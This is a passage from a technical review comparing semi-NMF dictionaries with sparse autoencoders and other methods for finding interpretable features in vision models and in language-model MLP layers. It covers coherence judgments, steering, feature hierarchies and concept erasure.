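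The drawback is that semi-NMF reconstructs activations less accurately. Using the reconstructed activations lowers a classifier's ImageNet accuracy by 6 percentage points for semi-NMF and by 2 for the TopK SAE. Semi-NMF's R² of 57%, far below PCA's 84%, also suggests a poor fit, as in Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 experiment. The smaller sample may have made the fit worse.

The clarity results for the same dictionaries differ from the judges' assessments. Semi-NMF ranks tenth of 12 on clarity, below the unmodified neurons, and ninth on polysemanticity. Both measures are meant to capture whether a feature's strongest images belong together, so their results should roughly match the judges'.

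One possible reason is that Clarity is calculated from 30 images, while the judges see nine. A feature might respond most strongly to nine dogs and then to a mixture of other things. Another is that the judges accept a shared texture or colour as a concept, while CLIP's vectors mostly reflect what the whole image depicts. A judge could group a striped cushion with a zebra crossing even if their CLIP vectors are far apart. Showing the judges a feature's 22nd to 30th strongest images would distinguish the two explanations, because semi-NMF's win rate should fall sharply only if the first is right.

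### The same comparison on a second model

Bağcı and colleagues repeated the full comparison on a vision transformer trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. On this model, semi-NMF had a win rate of 46.6% and ranked eighth.

| Method on the supervised ViT | Win rate (%) | C-Score | SIM@1 | R² (%) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUNE | 79.1 | 71.1 | 42.9 | 100 | 85.1 |
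| Archetypal SAE | 62.8 | 59.2 | 45.1 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| TopK SAE | 55.4 | 54.5 | 34.1 | 87.0 | 84.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 46.6 | 41.9 | 14.6 | 66.9 | 84.9 |
| PCA | 42.3 | 35.6 | 12.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Unmodified neurons | 39.8 | 36.4 | 11.3 | 100 | 85.1 |

The C-Score is close to Clarity, but it uses the network's own activations instead of CLIP. For each of a feature's 100 strongest images, it takes the activation at the spot where the feature is strongest and scales it to length one. If e<sub>i</sub> is this vector and w<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the feature there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted average of cosine similarities:

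$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j \,(e_i \cdot e_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has three images with weights 1, 1 and 0.5. If the first two vectors are identical and the third is perpendicular to them, C is 0.5. An unweighted average would be 0.33, because it would count the third image as much as the other two.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) distinguishes scores that need concept labels from scores that do not. Clarity and the C-Score need no labels, but they depend on a network's measure of image similarity, which a method can exploit. When Bağcı and colleagues used K-means centres of DINOv2's activations as features, the C-Score was 78.6, well above DUNE's 64.9. However, the judges ranked these features below neurons split at random, whose C-Score was 35.7. A high C-Score can therefore result merely from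 features pointing at dense regions of activation space.

SIM@1 is the most demanding of the paper's scores because it also counts images on which the feature is weak. Each feature is explained by one concept, and a separate image-and-text model estimates how strongly that concept is present in new images. The score is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those predicted from the concept, averaged over features and expressed as a percentage. Semi-NMF scores 14.6, barely more than the unmodified neurons, while the TopK SAE scores 34.1.

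On this model, semi-NMF features score somewhat better than PCA or the original neurons on every measure of interpretability, and clearly worse than the TopK SAE. The semi-NMF reconstruction loses a third of the variance but hardly lowers accuracy. The network was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so the information that matters for this task may lie in a few strong directions that even a poor reconstruction preserves.

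Nobody has explained why the judges ranked semi-NMF first on one model and eighth on the other. The dictionary size and judging procedure were the same, so the network, or how well semi-NMF happened to fit it, must make a large difference. The first place on DINOv2 shows that SAEs don't always give the most coherent features, but it isn't a reason to expect semi-NMF to rank first on other models.

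The paper's remaining tests leave out semi-NMF, so they don't help answer this question. They cover earlier layers, other vision models and other dictionary sizes, but only for DUNE and the four strongest SAEs. An appendix applies DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. The standard test used there counts a feature as active above 1% of its maximum, and DUNE's scores depended heavily on this threshold because its subunits often respond weakly. Semi-NMF's scores would probably be just as sensitive to the threshold, because its codes are rarely zero.

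### Two questions about a dictionary

An example shows how both papers could be right. Suppose images contain ten kinds of object, and one dictionary has ten features that all respond perfectly to dogs. Each feature's grid of strongest images shows only dogs, so a judge will find every feature coherent, but a search for features that match the other nine kinds will fail. A second dictionary has one feature for each kind of object, but each feature also responds strongly to a few unrelated images. This dictionary covers all ten kinds, but a judge comparing features for coherence will usually prefer those from the first.

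The first dictionary would do better with Bağcı and colleagues' judges, and the second would score higher on Beattie and colleagues' mAP and coverage. Semi-NMF dictionaries may contain many near-duplicate features, which would therefore not lower a win rate but would waste features in a search for 151 classes.

Weak activations also affect the measures differently. A feature can respond most strongly to dogs and more weakly to half of all images. The judges never see the weaker responses, but these responses lower the feature's average precision, because many patches without dogs then rank above dogs that activate the feature only moderately. They lower SIM@1 for the same reason, which fits semi-NMF's low score on the supervised model.

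Purity results from the ADE20K study support this account, because purity measures nearly the same thing as the judges assessed. Semi-NMF reaches 93% of the ReLU SAE's purity but only 39% of its mAP. Even in the study that favours SAEs, semi-NMF's strongest patches are almost as consistent as the SAE's, and most of its disadvantage comes from classes it misses or covers only in part.

The difference between the questions can't explain everything, though. If semi-NMF were simply good at coherence and bad at coverage, it would have done well on Clarity, and the judges would have preferred it on both models. The papers also used different networks and very different semi-NMF dictionaries, and neither used the other's measures.

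*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* uses a test that could assess class matching and coherence together. The test first finds the feature that best matches each labelled class, then shows a rater the seven held-out images on which that feature is strongest. The rater judges whether one concept explains the active regions in all seven images, and whether those regions cover the concept tightly and consistently. The paper has so far applied this test only to SAEs. Applying it to semi-NMF and an SAE with the same dictionary size and L0 would show whether the more coherent features also match the classes better.

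## Features from the MLP layers of language models

Much of the evidence on semi-NMF in language models comes from one paper, *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), in which Shafran, Geiger and Geva factorised the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. The Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2026 as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. The paper's main claims are that semi-NMF features detect concepts about as well as SAE features and are better at steering what the model writes.

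### From neurons to the residual stream

For an input h, an MLP block's neuron activations a and its output to the residual stream are

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\, a = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here σ is the nonlinear function and v<sub>i</sub> is column i of W<sub>out</sub>. Each neuron therefore has its own fixed vector, and its activation determines how much of that vector the block adds. In many current models, the block also multiplies the activations by gating values before applying W<sub>out</sub>.

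A semi-NMF feature z is a list of weights on the neurons, so the same matrix maps it to a direction in the residual stream:

$$f = W_{\text{out}}\, z = \sum_i z_i v_i$$

Suppose three neurons add the vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The feature (2, −1, 0) then corresponds to the direction (2, −2), and on a token where its code is 3, it contributes (6, −6) to the output. Because the map is linear, A ≈ ZY implies W<sub>out</sub>A ≈ (W<sub>out</sub>Z)Y, so factorising the activations also factorises the outputs, with the same codes.

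Shafran and colleagues keep only 1% of the neurons in each feature, about 143 in Llama, citing earlier findings that MLP layers tend to be sparse. Keeping so few also lets a researcher amplify some of a feature's neurons separately.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides independent evidence that neurons are good units for this purpose. It looked for circuits, the sets of internal units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Averaged over four tasks, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. The suggested reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role that the output axes lack.

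### A small dataset with planted concepts

Shafran and colleagues used only 200 sentences of training text. They drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They then fitted dictionaries of 100, 200, 300 and 400 features to each layer's activations on these sentences.

If the sentences average 20 to 25 tokens, A has 4,000 to 5,000 columns. For Llama, A then has fewer columns than rows, since each activation has 14,336 entries. With k = 400, there are two features for each sentence and only 10 to 12 activations per feature.

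Such data suit a small factorisation. Twenty topics recur ten times each, so a dictionary of 100 features has room for all of them and for some grammar. In ordinary text, 100 features would have to cover many thousands of topics. A small dictionary could miss most of these topics, just as semi-NMF with 256 features missed most of the labelled classes in ordinary photographs.

Some of the features are easy to recognise. One in Llama's first layer responds to "resonate" and related words. Another, in layer 23, responds to passages about historical records, such as stone carvings and forgotten texts.

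### Detecting concepts

The detection test checks whether a feature responds to new sentences that fit its description. GPT-4o-mini writes the description from the training passages with the largest codes for that feature. A language model then generates five sentences that express the described concept and five neutral ones.

For each sentence, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between the feature and every token's activation, and keep the highest value. They average these maxima over the activating sentences and over the neutral sentences, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

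$$S_{CD} = \log \frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}$$

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the ratio is 3 and the score is 1.10 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the feature responds equally to both kinds of sentence.

More than 75% of the semi-NMF features had positive scores across the layers and models tested. A direction with no connection to its description would score above zero about half the time, so the average scores are more informative. For Llama with 100 features, they range from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first, which correspond to typical ratios of about 1.6 and 20. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because attention has mixed less information from other tokens into its activations. Scores usually rose with the number of features, k, but in layer 12 of Gemma they fell.

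Semi-NMF did about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and sometimes better. It also beat SAEs of the same size trained on the same 200 sentences.

The test compares only the directions in each dictionary. It uses neither the SAE's encoder nor semi-NMF's nonnegative codes for new text, so it can't show what a trained encoder adds. It also starts with a feature and its description, so a dictionary could miss half of the 20 planted concepts without losing points.

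Cosine similarity has another drawback when the methods work in spaces of different sizes. The researchers chose it because, unlike a projection, it does not depend on the vectors' magnitudes. But it does depend on the number of dimensions, d. The typical cosine between unrelated random directions is about 1/√d, which is 0.008 for Llama's 14,336 neurons and 0.016 for its 4,096-dimensional MLP outputs. If neutral sentences behaved like random directions, the smaller denominator would add about 0.6 to a neuron-space feature's score, even if the feature matched its concept no better. Real activations are not random, so the advantage could be larger or smaller. This advantage affects only the comparison with the public SAEs, since the same-size SAEs also use the neuron space.

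### Steering generated text

A feature can respond to a concept without influencing what the model writes about it. To test for such influence, Shafran and colleagues prompted the model with "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model generated a continuation.

They tried seven intervention strengths, each defined by how far it moved the model's output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This puts features of different lengths on the same scale. They also tried the opposite direction, −f, because some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it. Eight continuations for each combination gave 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 texts per feature. GPT-4o-mini judged how strongly the texts expressed the concept and how fluent they were.

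The comparison covered 100 features per method in each tested layer of Llama and Gemma. Semi-NMF had higher combined scores for concept and fluency than both kinds of SAE in every layer. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept.

Semi-NMF's average in Llama rose from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. The standard deviation in layer 23 was 0.32, so individual features varied a lot, but with 100 features the uncertainty in the average is only about 0.03. In early layers, steering often produced the concept but made the text less fluent, because a change there passes through all the later layers.

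The result against difference-in-means is less impressive than it looks for the later layers, because the description of each feature there came from its effect on the output. The researchers converted f into a score for every token in the vocabulary and based the description on the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. They then judged a semi-NMF feature on whether it promoted a concept they had defined by the tokens it promotes. Difference-in-means had to find the same concept using 72 sentences about it and 72 neutral ones. The comparison is fairer in early layers, where descriptions came from the inputs. Shafran and colleagues attribute difference-in-means' weakness in those layers to unrelated topics in the sentences, which averaging does not fully remove.

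The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another possible source of error, especially as it also wrote the training sentences. The researchers had people assess 50 of the judged examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8 with the model's scores. The 95% interval for this sample size is about 0.67 to 0.88, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for people. The check doesn't rule out a slight bias in its scores towards one method.

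The set-up follows AxBench, a steering benchmark. AxBench uses a fixed list of concepts, while each unsupervised method finds its own, so the scores are not directly comparable with published AxBench results.

### How closely the SAEs match

The public SAEs were trained on far more text, but they decompose the outputs of the MLP block, whereas semi-NMF decomposes its neurons. This difference may explain some of semi-NMF's lead. The researchers also drew 100 features at random from each public dictionary, which is a fair way to measure the average feature. But someone who wanted to steer towards a particular concept would look for the best match in the whole dictionary, and a large dictionary offers many more candidates than one with 100 features.

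Comparing against the same-size SAEs removes the differences in location, data and dictionary size, but these SAEs were hard to train. Their features were active too often with weak sparsity settings, and many died with strong ones. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that small SAEs might do better with more tuning.

The researchers trained 252 SAEs, covering every combination of two designs, three learning rates and three sparsity levels for each of 14 model layers. They saved ten checkpoints of each SAE and chose among the 2,520 candidates using four new sentences per concept. For Llama, they based the choice on sparsity and on how well the model worked with the reconstructed activations. For Gemma, they used only the second criterion, because rewarding sparsity selected SAEs with many dead features.

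A wider search might not have helped much, because the data were so limited. An SAE with 100 features for Llama has to learn about 2.9 million encoder and decoder weights from 4,000 to 5,000 activations. Semi-NMF has no encoder, and the 1% rule leaves only about 14,300 nonzero numbers in its dictionary. Semi-NMF did better in this experiment, but its advantage may shrink or disappear with more text.

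The two methods also apply sparsity to different things. The TopK SAEs could use only 3, 5 or 10 of their 100 features per token, whereas semi-NMF's winner-take-all rule limits the number of neurons in each feature. Applying the same rule to the columns of an SAE's decoder would control for this difference. Without that control, we can't tell whether semi-NMF steers better because of the factorisation or because its features use few neurons.

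### Starting points and neuron sparsity

Tests on Llama suggest that neuron sparsity matters for steering. The table averages the published scores over six layers for detection and five for steering, all with 100 features. The default setting uses a random start and keeps 1% of neurons.

| Version of semi-NMF | Detection | Steering | Iterations to converge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 1.70 | 0.29 | 3,325 |
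| K-means start | 1.65 | 0.29 | 1,484 |
| SVD start | 1.69 | 0.27 | 2,474 |
| 5% of neurons kept | 1.60 | 0.25 | not reported |
| 10% of neurons kept | 1.61 | 0.22 | not reported |

In all five layers, the steering score was highest when 1% of neurons were kept. In layer 23, it fell from 0.45 at 1% to 0.34 at 10%. Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as the best setting for detection too, but this holds in only two of the six layers. Keeping 10% scored higher in the other four, though mostly by small margins. They did not report results without the rule.

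The three starting points differed mainly in speed. Their average scores were similar, but the runs may have found different features. Checking this would require pairing the features of different runs, as in the stability tests on vision models.

### What the evaluation leaves out

The paper reports no reconstruction error for semi-NMF, so readers can't place its results on a curve of error against L0 or tell how much of the activations the 1% rule discards. To choose their SAEs, the researchers measured how replacing activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's output. They could do the same for semi-NMF on the same held-out sentences.

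Barez and colleagues also left out PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components, because earlier work found that both do worse than SAEs in causal tests. For PCA, they cite a benchmark in which it did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detection and steering. The reason for leaving out ICA has become weaker, because ICA performed about as well as SAEs in a 2026 study by Liu and Han, which Barez and colleagues also cite. Liu and Han attribute the earlier poor results to unsuitable implementations.

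PCA would have been a useful control on these 200 sentences, even though it usually performs worse than SAEs. If PCA with 100 components and the same 1% rule scored as well as semi-NMF, the nonnegative codes would not explain the result.

Single neurons would be another informative control, and recent work makes it more important. Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that most neurons have one main function, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, from Anthropic researchers, reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If the best single neuron in each semi-NMF feature could detect and steer a concept almost as well as the whole feature, there would be little need to combine 143 neurons.

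Scale is the largest gap in the evidence. The benchmarks stopped at 400 features, and Shafran and colleagues leave dictionaries with thousands of features to future work because these need more engineering. Fitting a dictionary that large is possible, since Bağcı and colleagues fitted 6,144 features to a sample of a vision model's activations. It is unknown whether the features of a large semi-NMF dictionary would still steer a language model well. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations but that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. The survey's authors include Shafran and Geva, who developed the method.

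### Neurons for the days of the week

Because each feature is a short list of neurons, one can check which neurons related features share. Shafran and colleagues did this for the days of the week, using 200 generated sentences about dates and units of time. The features for the seven days shared a core set of neurons and overlapped little with randomly chosen other features. The Saturday and Sunday features shared more neurons with each other than with those for the working days.

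They then tested what these neurons do in GPT-2 Large. They used the prompt "I think that" again and amplified either the core neurons or the neurons that belonged to only one day's feature. The table shows how this changed the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other six days |
| --- | --- | --- |
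| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Core, shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 | all seven days rise |

The core neurons promote every day by a similar amount. A rise of 5.8 multiplies a token's odds by about 330 relative to a token whose logit stays the same. The neurons for a single day mainly separate that day from the others, and 40 of their 42 effects on other days are negative. Tuesday's neurons hardly raise Tuesday's logit, but they lower the other days' logits enough to make Tuesday about 15 times more likely relative to Wednesday, its nearest competitor.

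This is good evidence that the neuron groups have distinct effects in the model, and it would be hard to obtain from features that each involve thousands of neurons. But it covers one carefully chosen concept, and earlier work had already found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. An SAE trained on the same neurons, with the same limit on neurons per feature, might find the same groups.

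### Factorising the features again

Semi-NMF can also be applied to its own dictionary. If Z ≈ Z₁Y₁, where Z₁ has fewer columns than Z, then

$$A \approx ZY \approx Z_1 Y_1 Y,$$

and Y₁ shows how much each broader feature in Z₁ contributes to each narrower feature in Z. Shafran and colleagues repeated this step to go from 400 features to 200, 100 and 50, then adjusted all the factors together by gradient descent to reduce the error. In GPT-2 Small, features for individual days merged into broader ones for the weekend or the middle of the week, and then into one for days in general. SAEs show the reverse pattern, known as feature splitting, when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones.

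Forcing 400 features into 50 will always produce some hierarchy, so the researchers tested whether the hierarchy predicts effects on the model's output. They built two-level hierarchies with 500 and 200 features from 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts. For each broad "parent" feature, they took the ten tokens that each of its narrower "children" promoted most and counted how many were also among the parent's top 50. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen features. The children promoted almost entirely different tokens from one another.

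Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the network rather than being an artefact of the method, but the control is too weak to support that conclusion. In the least-squares step, each parent is a weighted combination of the narrower features, so it will tend to promote some of the same tokens even if the grouping is arbitrary. A stricter control would combine random sets of narrow features into artificial parents and measure how many of the tokens these parents cover.

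### Erasing concepts from a model

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses semi-NMF features to remove knowledge from a model's weights. The researchers tried to erase 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For each concept, they factorised every MLP layer's activations on 300 sentences from related Wikipedia pages and 300 unrelated sentences. They kept features whose average code was more than twice as high on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the unrelated ones. They then used a language model to describe each remaining feature and check whether the description fitted the concept. They removed the selected features' directions from the weights that the relevant neurons use to read from and write to the residual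 stream.

In the selection step, the language model judged each feature separately by the tokens that activated it and by the tokens it promoted. In Llama, an average of 90.3 features per concept passed on the tokens that activated them, but only 11.4 passed on the tokens they promoted. In Gemma, the averages were 28.2 and 7.1. Apparently, many features that respond to a concept do little to promote its vocabulary directly, which is why detection and steering can give different results.

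The main SAE-based alternative was CRISP, which fine-tunes the model to suppress the SAE features most specific to the concept. The table gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, averaged over five concepts and five random seeds. Complete erasure would reduce accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Retraining used text that covered the concept but did not contain the answers, to test how much knowledge came back.

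| Model | Method | Erased concept | Erased concept after retraining | Similar topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | Semi-NMF | 48.1% | 54.1% | 68.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CRISP | 39.4% | 62.6% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semi-NMF | 45.0% | 54.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRISP | 32.6% | 74.2% | 69.9% |

CRISP suppressed the concepts more at first, but much of the knowledge returned after retraining. Semi-NMF erased less but lost less of its effect. Suslik and colleagues attribute this kind of robustness to editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model, so the result is weak evidence about whether semi-NMF features are better than SAE features.

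PISCES is a closer comparison because it also edits MLP weights without fine-tuning, but uses SAE features. On eight concepts, semi-NMF reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 45.2% in Gemma and 38.2% in Llama, while PISCES left it at 60.5% and 51.5%. However, semi-NMF also reduced accuracy on similar topics more, to 61.5% and 67.0%, compared with 78.8% and 82.0% for PISCES. When the models wrote their own answers, PISCES erased more, leaving 6.5% and 5.3% of answers about the concept correct, compared with 18.2% and 10.0% for semi-NMF. PISCES was designed for written answers, while the researchers tuned both methods on multiple-choice questions, so neither set of features has a clear advantage.
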